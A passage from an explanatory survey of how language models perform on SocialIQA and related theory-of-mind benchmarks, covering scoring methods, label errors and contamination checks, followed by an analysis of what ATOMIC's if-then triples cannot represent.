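| ToMBench | 61.8% | 68.8% | 63.6% | 65.7% |
| SocialIQA | 77.3% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| SimpleToM (applying knowledge of others' minds) | 61.8% | 96.8% | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| EmoBench (emotions) | 59.2% | 70.1% | 53.1% | 68.0% |
| MotiveBench (motives) | 68.8% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
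| Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | 55.0% | 70.8% | 56.2% | 65.8% |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6% | 50.8% | 45.8% | 49.4% |

The reasoning rewards helped on the hard test, where the 8B model reached only 50.4% when rewarded for the gold answer alone. On SocialIQA, the full method gained the equivalent of five more correct answers out of 1,954 questions.

SocialIQA's labels may set a ceiling on scores, since people match only about 87% of its gold answers. That can explain why the 8B model's score did not rise by 20 points, but not why it barely rose. o3 reached 82.9% in the same study, so the 8B model had at least five points left to gain. Model size made little difference, since Qwen3-32B scored 77.7% before any of this training.

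The other possibility is that the training transferred poorly. The gain on SimpleToM may not be strong evidence against this, because nearly two-thirds of it came from questions about whether someone's behaviour was reasonable. Accuracy on those questions rose from 33.7% to 99.5%, a change so large that training may have reversed a consistent habit in the model's answers instead of teaching it a broad new skill. The MotiveBench results are also less impressive than they look, because Qwen3-8B had scored 79.3% there when told not to reason first, and the 4B model hardly improved.

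The gains on Hi-ToM and EmoBench are harder to dismiss. The most likely explanation is that the 700 questions taught the models to keep track of who has seen and knows what, which few SocialIQA questions require. Most SocialIQA questions are about what people typically want or feel, and 700 questions could add little to what Qwen3 had already learned about that. Without the structure reward, training even lowered the 8B model's SocialIQA score to 73.1%, though the model reached 61.3% on the hard test.

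Some researchers have since moved from multiple-choice questions to whole conversations, which have no gold answer. In *SocialRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to pursue a private goal, such as getting a reluctant teammate to do a favour, without damaging the relationship. After every turn, a second model writes yes-or-no checks on qualities such as progress towards the goal and care for the other person, and the share of checks passed becomes part of the reward. The trained models' scores for achieving their goals rose by 9.2 percentage points on average. This avoids doubtful gold answers, but the models now learn whatever social behaviour the second model's checks favour.

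## How well do models do on SocialIQA, and what does the score mean?

GPT-3 answered 55% of SocialIQA's development questions correctly in 2022. In 2026, OpenAI's o3 answered 83% correctly, about four points below the human score of 86.9%. Models have improved a great deal, but part of the rise comes from a change in how researchers ask the questions, and some of the answers marked correct are doubtful.

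### From GPT-3 to o3

In their 2022 study, Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved questions of the same type, then counted the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The largest version scored 55%. Going from 10 examples to 35 added only one point.

GPT-3 scored 5 to 15 points lower on questions about other people than on questions about the person who acts. In one example, Aubrey makes extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which fits Aubrey better. The gold answer is to let Aubrey know that she is appreciated.

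The model also did poorly on part of ToMi, a set of two-choice questions about stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another person is out of the room. It correctly answered 90% to 100% of the questions about where the object actually was, but at most 60% of those about where a person would think it was.

Sap and colleagues argued from these results that making models larger was probably not the best route to social intelligence, since the largest GPT-3 had done only slightly better than the smaller ones. They suspected that the kind of text used for training limits what models can learn about people, and suggested choosing text with more interaction in it, designing models around people, or having models learn language by interacting. But they also cited a score of 73% from Google's PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3, which suggested that size could help.

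The table shows how scores have changed since. The 2023 results come from *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* by Shapira, Levy and colleagues, who used a random sample of 400 questions. The 2026 results come from Wu and colleagues' paper on Social-R1.

| Model | Published | How it answered | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | most probable answer text | 1,954 | 55% |
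| text-davinci-003, a later GPT-3 | 2023 | most probable answer text | 400 | 55% |
| text-davinci-003 | 2023 | written reasoning, then a choice | 400 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | choice from the three options | 400 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 2026 | choice from the three options | 1,954 | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2026 | choice from the three options | 1,954 | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 2026 | choice from the three options | 1,954 | 82.7% |
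| o3 | 2026 | choice from the three options | 1,954 | 82.9% |
| People | 2019 | choice from the three options | 900 | 86.9% |

GPT-4 had reached 79% by the spring of 2023, so most of the improvement came within about a year. Scores rose roughly four points over the next three years.

The rise in scores does not settle the argument about scale, because the later models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Their developers also trained them to follow instructions and, in the case of o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason before answering.

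Nobody seems to have published SocialIQA scores for newer models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Researchers often use harder tests for recent models. For example, *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT 5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and its hard tests of understanding people included ToMBench.

### Which gaps are real?

A score on 1,954 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of the same kind. The usual 95% margin of error is

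$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of questions. For a score of 83%, this gives 1.7 points either way, and for GPT-4o's 78.4% it gives 1.8.

o3 and GPT-5 are 0.2 points apart, or four questions, so the test cannot separate them. Both are more than four points ahead of GPT-4o. The margin for a difference between two such scores is about 2.5 points, so those leads are real. People are four points ahead of o3, which also exceeds the margin of about 2.8 points for that comparison.

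DeepSeek-R1 is harder to rank because its score is 2.3 points below o3's and 2.2 above GPT-4o's, both just inside the margin of error. That margin is calculated as if the models' mistakes were unrelated, but models tend to miss the same hard questions. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

o3 got 45 more questions right than DeepSeek-R1. A lead of 45 exceeds chance if the two models differed on fewer than about 525 questions. Two models with these scores and unrelated mistakes would differ on about 580, so even a modest overlap in their mistakes would make the gap real. It probably is, though only the answers to individual questions could confirm it.

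These margins don't include the effect of the prompt, which can be larger. When Wu and colleagues asked o3 to reason step by step in its answer, its score fell from 82.9% to 79.6%, below DeepSeek-R1's.

### How the scoring method changes the result

Sap and colleagues scored each answer separately, without giving GPT-3 the three options together. Borchmann (2024) argues in *In Case You Missed It* that this is unfair to the model, because some questions make sense only as a comparison. For example, nobody can say whether a puppy is the heaviest animal on a list without seeing the list. Many SocialIQA questions also require comparison, because all three feelings offered may be reasonable and the task is to choose the best one.

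Borchmann tested twelve base models on SocialIQA with both methods. Base models have been pretrained but not trained further as chatbots. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Model | Answers scored separately | Options shown together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 51.2% | 72.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 56.2% | 78.6% |

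Three generations of Llama score within one point of each other when each answer option is scored separately, but the newest leads the oldest by almost 13 points when the models are shown the options. Separate scoring therefore hides real progress, which weakens Sap and colleagues' evidence that larger models gain little. Borchmann also disputes the 30-point gap between GPT-3 and people, since the people saw all three options.

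Comparing scores from different testing methods can be misleading. Meta reported 52.2% for Llama 3 70B and Alibaba reported 77.9% for Qwen 14B, a gap of almost 26 points. Borchmann re-ran the tests and inferred that Meta had scored each answer separately, while Alibaba had shown the model the answer options. Using either method for both models gives a gap of between five and six points.

Some still defend separate scoring because it gives the same result every time and does not depend on the order of the options, whereas a model that sees the options together may favour the first one. Borchmann concedes this but considers it the smaller problem.

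Asking for written reasoning helped weaker models more than stronger ones. In Shapira and colleagues' test, it raised text-davinci-003 from 60% to 68% but lowered GPT-4 from 79% to 72%. In Wu and colleagues' results, GPT-4o gained about one point, GPT-5 lost about one and o3 lost three. o3 already reasons before answering, so asking for more may add little. Many SocialIQA questions also need only one step of reasoning, and a longer argument gives a model more chances to settle on a wrong answer.

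In Wu and colleagues' results, written reasoning made the largest difference for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 46.2% without it and 75.7% with it. Reasoning ability probably does not explain the whole gap. On the seven other social tests in the study, written reasoning raised the model's score by at most nine points and sometimes lowered it. The earlier Llama 3 70B also scored 72.9% in Borchmann's test without written reasoning. A fault in the prompt format or in how a program read the answers could account for much of the gap.

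### Are the gold answers right?

Each SocialIQA question has one gold answer, but several answers may be reasonable. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) checked how often the gold answer is also the most plausible one. They had five people rate each answer to 125 randomly chosen questions from SocialIQA's development set, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). No one rated more than one answer to the same question, so the raters could not compare the options.

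In 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%), the answer with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. One of these is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the gold answer.

Palta and colleagues then read the 28 flagged questions and an equal number of the others. Most of the others had no obvious fault. Among the flagged ones, the two most common problems were ambiguity and a mismatch between the question and its answers:

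- **Ambiguity.** Aubrey is a mess and Robin changes her into clean clothes. Robin could be "a kind caretaker" or "a reliable friend", depending on how the two know each other.
- **Mismatch.** Riley is looking at Jesse's new haircut, and the question is what will happen to Jesse. The options are to compliment Jesse, to go for a haircut and to see Jesse's haircut, none of which can happen to Jesse.

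A few questions had no good answer. In one, Skylar goes back to check the stove, and the options for what Skylar needed to do beforehand are "anxious", "good" and having turned on the toaster.

The 22.4% figure is not the share of gold answers that are wrong. With 125 questions, its margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. Each rating is an average over five people, whose agreement was modest (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so two answers with close ratings can easily switch order.

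Rating an answer alone is also a different task from choosing among three. Palta and colleagues had at least five people answer each full question. The majority choice matched SocialIQA's gold answer over 87% of the time, but it matched the answer rated highest on its own only 77.9% of the time. The flagged questions are therefore best treated as possible errors, most of which have a defensible gold answer.

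### How much of the remaining gap comes from the labels?

GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 53.8% of the flagged questions, 89.9% of the rest and 81.7% overall. These percentages fit only if the flagged group had 26 questions and the rest 89:

$$\frac{14}{26} = 53.8\% \qquad \frac{80}{89} = 89.9\% \qquad \frac{14+80}{26+89} = \frac{94}{115} = 81.7\%$$

The percentages for the eight other models fit the same totals. The ten missing questions are probably the ten solved examples that Palta and colleagues put in every prompt.

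GPT-4 answered 14 of the 26 flagged questions correctly, so its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The difference between the two groups is still too large to be due to chance.

People matched the gold answer on 71.2% of the flagged questions (18.5 questions, with the half presumably from a tied vote) and 94.4% of the rest (84 questions). GPT-4 matched it on 8.5 fewer questions overall. The flagged questions, whose gold answers are open to doubt, made up less than a quarter of the total but about half of that gap (4.5 questions).

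The same data give a rough ceiling. A model that always chose the most popular answer would have matched the gold answer on 89.1% of these questions (margin of error about 82% to 94%). o3's 82.9% on the full set is just inside that range, so it may be several points below the ceiling or almost at it. The raters all lived in the United States, so the ceiling reflects agreement with people living there.

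A model that scored much above 90% would probably be choosing some answers that most people reject, which would be a reason to suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the dataset.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

A model fine-tuned on SocialIQA can learn some of those habits from the answers alone, as BERT-large did. That shortcut matters for o3 or GPT-5 only if their developers used SocialIQA's questions in training.

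The answer options can also influence a model's reasoning. Wu and colleagues counted how often models referred to the options while working through social questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B often did so more than five times in the opening stage, when they should have been identifying facts in the story. The researchers' own model, trained with rewards for reasoning from the story, hardly mentioned the options until the end.

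They also had people check the reasoning behind 80 answers, step by step. The strong models used for comparison noticed the relevant facts more than 80% of the time, but their success rate fell by nearly 25 points at the next step, working out what those facts meant. A version of Qwen3-8B that they trained only for correct answers often chose the right option even though its earlier steps were wrong.

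Wu and colleagues think this supports their view that models pick an option before they reason. Looking at the options early is not a fault in itself, since people taking a test do it too, and Borchmann's argument for showing the options depends on comparing them. But when a model does this, a correct choice shows only that it can recognise a good inference. A chatbot has to come up with the inference unaided to respond well to someone's bad news.

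A model's training data may also contain benchmark questions, a problem called contamination. SocialIQA's development questions and their gold answers have been public since 2019, so they could easily be in the web text used to train models. No one appears to have measured this directly for SocialIQA. A simple check would be to compare a model's accuracy on the development questions with its accuracy on the test questions, whose answers are still hidden.

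Another possible check uses the mistakes in a benchmark. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested 114 models on seven benchmarks, which did not include SocialIQA. They fitted a formula from educational testing to each question:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

$P$ is the probability that a model gives the gold answer, $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty. The value $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weakest models succeed with probability $c$ and the strongest with probability $d$.

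On a sound question, $d$ should be close to 1. If models choose the gold answer less often as they get stronger, a curve with $d = 0$ fits better, and the gold answer is probably wrong. GPT-5.4 compared several strong models' assessments of the 200 questions that showed this pattern most clearly, and judged the gold answer wrong in 95% of them.

A model that agrees with wrong gold answers may have seen them before. One reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with the wrong answers detected 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say the cause could be leaked questions or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but that their data cannot distinguish between the two.

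The questions that Palta and colleagues flagged allow a crude version of this check. If GPT-4 had memorised SocialIQA's answers, it should have matched the gold answer about as often on flagged questions as on the others. It matched far fewer of the flagged ones, which is evidence against wholesale memorisation, though not against a few leaked questions. Yi 9B, a much smaller model, matched 73.1% of the flagged answers, while the other eight models averaged 51%. Memorisation could explain that lead, but it amounts to fewer than six questions, and people matched 71.2%, so it may also be luck or good judgment.

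### The same models on harder tests

The general models that Wu and colleagues tested did much worse on some of the study's other social tests, four of which appear here beside SocialIQA.

| Model | SocialIQA | ToMBench-Hard (held-out part) | Hi-ToM (beliefs about beliefs) | TactfulToM (white lies) | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9% | 44.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 82.7% | 40.9% | 63.2% | 46.7% | 73.6% |
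| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.6% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 69.7% | 71.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 37.3% | 60.3% | 52.7% | 66.6% |

o3 and GPT-5 are level on SocialIQA but 22 points apart on white lies. DeepSeek-R1, slightly behind both on SocialIQA, beats them there. These scores also depend on the prompt, since GPT-5 rose from 46.7% to 65.5% on white lies when it had to write out its reasoning.

SimpleToM shows one way models may fail. GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of the questions about what a person knows, but only 74% of those about what the person would do and 49% of those about whether the behaviour was reasonable. When the prompt also drew attention to the person's state of mind, it scored 99% overall. GPT-5 could evidently work out what someone knew, but often did not use this to predict or judge their behaviour unless prompted.

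People score 87% to 89% on ToMBench-Hard. GPT-5's score of 41% seems to come from the 100 questions held back for testing, so its margin of error is about ten points. Wu and colleagues also report 56% for GPT-5 on the whole set, but that figure counts six abilities equally, although some have far more questions than others. Weighting by the number of questions gives about 51%. All three scores are more than 30 points below people's.

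Some of that gap may come from the gold answers here too. In one example, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, her mother prefers museums, and Isabella invites Ethan on a trip. The story doesn't include anything about what Ethan likes. DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest trek, but the gold answer is the museum tour. On the questions about intentions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 57%, while GPT-5 scored 26%, about the same as random guessing among four options. A strong model that scores this low may be giving answers that differ from the gold answers in some consistent way. But people could not have scored close to 90% if most of the gold answers were bad.

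Researchers had already seen this pattern in 2023 models. Shapira and colleagues started from a classic psychology test in which a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Someone who reads the label but has never seen inside the bag should believe that it holds chocolate. An earlier test set had only stories of this kind, so a model could get full marks by always predicting a mistaken belief.

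Shapira and colleagues therefore added stories with a correct label, and others in which a small change lets the person learn the truth or makes the label useless. The bag might be transparent, the person might be unable to read, or a trustworthy friend might say what is inside. The set has 183 questions based on 40 stories. The models did worse on the altered stories, which suggests that they had partly learned the pattern of the familiar ones. On another test, about remarks that accidentally hurt someone, the best of 15 models did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer.

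Shapira and colleagues found that the best models generally did better on the older of their six tests. They think that researchers write harder tests as models improve. Older tests have also had more time to leak into training text.

### Does a high score predict success elsewhere?

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether models that do well on commonsense benchmarks also do well on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, following indirect requests and tracking mistaken beliefs. It used four benchmarks, including SocialIQA, and 23 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

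The benchmarks predicted models' rankings well on mistaken beliefs and on a test of physical events, but poorly on most of the other tasks. A model's rank differed by an average of six places out of 23 between a benchmark and a task, and the two top threes typically shared no more than about one model. Benchmarks were no better at predicting rankings on tasks about the same subject, so SocialIQA was not a particularly good predictor of social tasks. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, none of the remaining correlations was statistically reliable.

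They also tried a cleaned version of SocialIQA that keeps about 1,300 of the 2,000 development questions. Removing bad questions makes a score easier to interpret, but they found that the models ranked much as they did on the original, and found no reliable evidence that the cleaned version better predicted performance on the other tasks.

The study tested only 23 models, so an effect would have to be strong to show up after so many adjustments. Gevers and Daelemans scored each answer by the probability of its text, and Borchmann's results suggest that this method shrinks the differences between models on SocialIQA. Showing the models the answer options might have produced a ranking that predicted more. None of the models was as strong as o3 or GPT-5.

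### What newer tests measure

SocialIQA gives credit only for picking the best of three answers. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has models rank three possible responses to a situation from most to least appropriate, and gives no credit for a partly correct order. A model therefore has to recognise the least appropriate response as well as the best one. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

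Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 75.1% on this test, compared with 70.4% for 14 people. The models did worst on communication, especially multi-turn conversations, nonverbal signals and keeping in step with the other person. People also did worst on communication. Experts set the correct order, so a model that outscores people agrees with the experts more often than the average participant did. The test has only 137 items, all set in Chinese contexts.

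Results from *ZenGen* (2026) suggest that the multiple-choice format itself has become easy. On its test, SoMBench, 20 models averaged 94.5% on questions with a single correct option. But the best overall score across all question formats was 72.1%, from Claude Opus 4.8, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 69%.

*PsycheMME* (2026) uses videos, so models have to interpret behaviour from images and sound. It also checks whether evidence supports a correct answer, which SocialIQA cannot do. On 110 open questions, Claude's answers averaged 52 words and scored 76.4, while Gemini's averaged 16 words and scored 67.3. But on the 38 questions where both got full credit, Gemini scored 97.2 on the evidence check and Claude scored 90.4. Longer answers may therefore earn credit partly by covering more possibilities.

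Some tests cover influencing people as well as understanding them. In *PerSo* (2026), a test about realistic attempts at persuasion, the open model Qwen-3.5-397B got 76% right and the best human participant got 75%, a difference too small to mean much.

*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by human votes instead of scoring them against fixed answers. Each model plays a character in one of 5,702 scenes, such as a successful founder meeting a former colleague whose department is in trouble. It writes what the characters think and feel, then the next line of dialogue. At least three trained annotators compare each pair of replies. GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and Doubao Seed 1.8 ranked highest of the 15 models. Some models did far worse than others they match in mathematics and coding.

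Six of the ten most common themes in the annotators' comments were about what the character did, such as failing to calm a conflict or to follow through on something. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are worse at acting than at understanding. The comments are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a clumsy reply is easier to notice than the subtle misreading of someone's feelings that may have caused it.

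## What kinds of social inference does the if-then form leave out?

Several newer tests give a model a whole conversation or scene. An ATOMIC triple contains only a short event, a relation and an inference, so it can't represent anything that depends on the rest of the story. Researchers have measured several of the resulting gaps and tried to fill most of them with more data in nearly the same format.

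### Context

In one online conversation, a speaker mentions drinking at bars. A program that matches words between the conversation and ATOMIC 2020 finds "PersonX likes to drink, xAttr, thirsty". The triple is reasonable in general, but the speaker soon explains that they meet women at bars, so thirst is irrelevant here.

Gao, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ComFact*, measured how often this happens. They matched ATOMIC 2020's entries to lines from conversations, short stories and film summaries. Two workers judged each match from the line alone. If its relevance was unclear, workers judged it again with the two lines before, and then with the two lines after. Only about a quarter of the entries found by word matching were fully relevant. Depending on the source, 22% to 39% of the relevant entries became clearly relevant only once workers had seen the surrounding lines.

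A triple can be true but irrelevant, so these figures mainly show how little of a graph applies at any given moment. Gao and colleagues also trained models to pick out the relevant triples. The best had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.77, while people scored between 0.90 and 0.95. The real gap is probably smaller, because the reported scores imply that people judged a sample with a larger share of relevant triples, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The models did worse on ATOMIC's social triples than on the mostly physical ones from ConceptNet.

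Some triples inferred from a single sentence are wrong given the rest of the story. Given only the sentence "Ella walked around the property", COMET might infer that she wanted to admire the view. But the story has just mentioned her high water bill, so she is more likely to be looking for a leak. *Paragraph-level Commonsense Transformers with Recurrent Memory* (Gabriel, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce PARA-COMET, a version of COMET that reads a whole five-sentence story before generating inferences about one of its sentences.

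Paying people to write inferences for whole stories would have cost too much, so Gabriel and colleagues took inferences from COMET or from ATOMIC entries about similar events. They then used a language model to select the five that best fitted the story for each sentence and type of inference. The resulting training data was rough. Workers who checked a sample found only about a third of the inferences relevant, though they applied a strict standard.

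PARA-COMET still improved on COMET. Workers rated 77.4% of the inferences from its best version as plausible or true, compared with 63.7% for COMET. On 111 examples from personal blogs, which the researchers judged themselves, the figures were 70% and 48%. In one of these examples, lightning has destroyed a router and the narrator writes, "We got the new equipment right away." COMET was given only that sentence and inferred that the narrator wanted to be a good cook.

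In an automatic check for contradictions, the version that workers rated best did only slightly better than COMET, contradicting the story about 45% of the time compared with 46% to 49%. The model used for this check was trained to compare single sentences, so it may be a poor judge of stories.

### Exceptions

The ATOMIC paper's opening example is "X repels Y's attack", after which X might want to file a police report. That inference becomes more likely if Y is a stranger who tried to grab X's bag, but it fails if X and Y are sparring in a karate class. This is defeasible inference, in which new evidence can weaken or overturn a reasonable conclusion.

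In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) built a dataset of such cases called Defeasible NLI (natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another). Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise neither proves nor rules out, and an update that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, people performing on a stage are probably performing for an audience, but not if we learn that they are at a rehearsal (*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, 2024). Crowdworkers wrote several updates of each kind for every hypothesis.

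In the easier task, a model reads an update and decides whether it strengthens or weakens the hypothesis. In the harder task, the model writes an update to strengthen or weaken the hypothesis. Models trained on the data wrote an update with the intended effect at most 68% of the time, less often than humans did.

According to *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021), 42,977 of the 231,067 examples started from ATOMIC. The others came from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, and from a collection of social norms. The ATOMIC portion is small compared with ATOMIC's 877,108 triples, each of which could have many exceptions.

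A choice between "strengthens" and "weakens" is also coarse, because an update can support one part of a conclusion and undermine another. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) split the hypotheses in 1,761 items from the SNLI part into their smallest claims and rated by hand how the update affected each claim, from −2 (strongly weakens) to +2 (strongly strengthens).

ATOMIC 2020's HinderedBy relation records obstacles to an event, not exceptions to the inferences we draw from it. "X adopts a cat, HinderedBy, X is allergic to cats" gives a reason the adoption might not happen. It doesn't show which of our inferences about someone who has adopted a cat would fail, or when. An entry would need a fourth part to record the fact that overturns an inference.

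### Negation

Given the event "X opposes racism", COMET inferred that X intends to be a racist. In *I'm Not Mad*, Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues (2021) trace such mistakes to COMET's training data, ATOMIC, in which only 2.1% of events are negated.

A program can't work out what a negated event implies by reversing the inferences for the ordinary event. Someone who puts a potato in the oven probably wants to make dinner, and someone who doesn't may want the same thing, because people seldom mention what a person didn't do unless there was an alternative, such as using the microwave. Some inferences do change when one action replaces another. Eating a cheeseburger and eating a salad both suggest hunger, but only the salad suggests that the person is healthy.

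Jiang and colleagues therefore collected inferences for the opposites of ATOMIC's events. Their graph, ANION, has 22,483 negated or contradictory versions of those events, with 627,042 inferences under the same nine relations. They trained COMET on ANION and ATOMIC together. They also trained a filter to reject inferences that suit only the opposite event, such as "athletic" for "X does not skate around". To make wrong examples, they took inferences that workers had written for only one of two opposite events and attached them to the other.

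The table shows the share of inferences that workers found plausible. The last column counts only the inferences that the filter kept.

| Kind of event | Example | COMET trained on ATOMIC | Trained on ATOMIC and ANION | With the filter as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | X plays the piano | 55.2% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Negated with "not" | X does not play the piano | 35.8% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
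| Other negative wording | X refuses to be in a relationship | 36.9% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Opposite, with no negative word | X eats a salad (the original event was eating a hamburger) | 46.7% | 50.7% | 53.9% |

Jiang and colleagues report that the two methods together close 73% to 85% of the gap between ordinary and negated events. But they compare filtered inferences for negated events with unfiltered ones for ordinary events. If the filter applies to both, the gap shrinks by about 60%. The filter also rejects some plausible inferences. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to the original COMET's inferences about "not" events, about a quarter of those it rejected were plausible.

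Training on ANION slightly lowered COMET's score on ordinary events. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happened because the model generated more specific inferences, which hold in fewer situations. For "X is really sad", the original COMET produced "X cries", while the model trained on ANION produced "X thinks about the past".

Negation is the easiest of these gaps to fill, because "X does not play the piano" fits the first slot of a triple as well as any other event. The problem was mostly a lack of examples. By 2026, researchers were using language models to add negation to millions of existing triples.

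### Chains

Most of ATOMIC's inferences don't lead to further inferences, so Shen, Wu and Xia trained a model to add the missing links. One new chain runs from going home to becoming sleepy to going to bed.

When people judged randomly chosen chains of if-then links, they found 69% of the two-step ones reasonable, 62% of the three-step ones and 50% of the four-step ones. A chain can fail even when each link is sound. In an example from Shen and colleagues, Beethoven owned a piano and a piano is black, but nothing follows about Beethoven and the colour. When they kept only chains whose first and last events were also directly linked, the figures rose to 84%, 77% and 74%.

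They then tested whether the chains help a model predict what happens next. They trained BART, the language model behind one version of COMET, to write the next event in a chain. One model was given only the first event and the other was given the first four. The longer context improved the scores only slightly. BLEU-1, which counts matching single words, rose from 48.57 to 48.63, and BLEU-2, which also counts matching pairs, rose from 14.24 to 14.93.

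One likely reason is that the events in the middle of a chain also lack context. "Y says yes" makes sense as an inference from a marriage proposal, but on its own it doesn't specify what Y agreed to. Y might next hug X, start a new job or lend someone a car, and adding more links to the chain won't restore the missing information.

### Beliefs

ATOMIC has no relation for what a person believes. If X moves Y's keys to a drawer while Y is out, ATOMIC's relations can record that Y will want to find the keys and will feel annoyed, but not where Y thinks the keys are. Sap and colleagues write in the ATOMIC paper that the kind of knowledge in the graph lets people develop theories of mind, but its three relations about mental states cover only intentions and feelings. ATOMIC 2020 expanded the list to 23 relations without adding one for beliefs.

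Workers typed their answers freely, so one of them could have entered "thinks the keys are on the table" as an effect on Y, but no question prompted them to. That answer would also hold only if Y hadn't seen X move the keys, which an event written as "X moves Y's keys" doesn't specify. The format therefore lacks both a relation for beliefs and the context needed to infer them. Nested beliefs, such as what X thinks Y knows, are harder still to capture because they put one person's mental state inside another's, and no relation covers that.

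A model could learn everything in ATOMIC and still fail a test about mistaken beliefs, and adding more triples of the existing kinds would not fix this.

### Is most of ATOMIC generic?

One study seems to show a much larger gap. Balogh, who used 2,000 ATOMIC entries in work on Schank's primitives, first sorted the entries by what changes in them, using a pattern-matching program. The program labeled 76.9% of them "generic" and the rest as changes in possession (8.5%), emotion (8.3%), state (4.3%), knowledge (1.1%) and location (0.8%). Taken at face value, this result would mean that about three-quarters of ATOMIC has no definite content.

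A second breakdown of the 2,000 sampled entries counts 405 about what someone wants, 355 about what someone is like, 193 about what someone needs and 132 about what someone intends. These 1,085 entries don't belong in any of the five named categories, so they probably make up about 70% of the generic ones. "PersonX wants to chat with PersonY" is specific, but the program had no category for wants. The 76.9% figure therefore reflects the limits of the pattern matcher more than the content of ATOMIC. Balogh acknowledges that a better method of converting the text, perhaps using a language model, would find finer distinctions.

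The 1.1% for knowledge depends on the same program, which may have missed some phrases about finding things out. Still, the figure was 3.4% for GLUCOSE, the collection of causal explanations for short stories. The difference is weak evidence, but it fits the fact that ATOMIC has no relation for what people know or believe.

Balogh's analysis also can't reveal kinds of inference that ATOMIC's relations don't cover. The program turned xWant entries into changes in what people want, xReact entries into changes in what they feel, and xAttr entries into changes in what they are like. These were the three most common types of change, partly because of how the program read the data.

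### The case for short entries

Sap and colleagues wanted scale, coverage and quality, and short entries without context made the first two feasible. Annotating events in context would take many more answers. PARA-COMET uses about 98,000 five-sentence stories, and asking ATOMIC's nine questions about every sentence would mean 4.4 million questions. Even one answer to each would make five times as many answers as ATOMIC has triples, and they would apply only to those stories. A short entry about walking around a property can apply to any story in which someone does so.

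Short entries are also easy to reuse. PARA-COMET, ANION and the ATOMIC part of Defeasible NLI started from ATOMIC's events or inferences, and ComFact did the same with ATOMIC 2020. Hwang and colleagues defend two uses for a graph like ATOMIC, as a store of facts to look up and as training material for a model that writes new ones. An entry used for training need not fit any particular story, because the trained model can adapt what it has learned.

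A program can also store general knowledge and decide later what is relevant. Gao and colleagues tested this on CEM, the empathetic chatbot that gets its inferences from COMET. They used one of their trained models to remove irrelevant inferences before CEM wrote its replies. The replies then matched human ones more closely, with an average improvement of 9.8%, though they were hardly more varied.

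But a filter can only choose among the inferences it receives. If COMET generates the inferences that Ella wants exercise or a nice view, removing both doesn't add one about the leak. PARA-COMET could generate that inference because its input included the sentence about the water bill.

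## Whose common sense do the datasets record?

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote ATOMIC's inferences and SocialIQA's answers in English. Sap and colleagues do not report the workers' nationality, age or native language for either dataset. Bhatia and Shwartz (2023), in *GD-COMET*, call ATOMIC's workers "North American" and cite the ATOMIC paper, but that paper gives no nationality.

Two details suggest that ATOMIC's workers were American. The ATOMIC team compared its pay with the American minimum wage, and in ATOMIC a person who calls the police has to dial 911, the emergency number in the United States and Canada. But Mechanical Turk also has many workers in India, as Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) point out in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, and some of them may have contributed.

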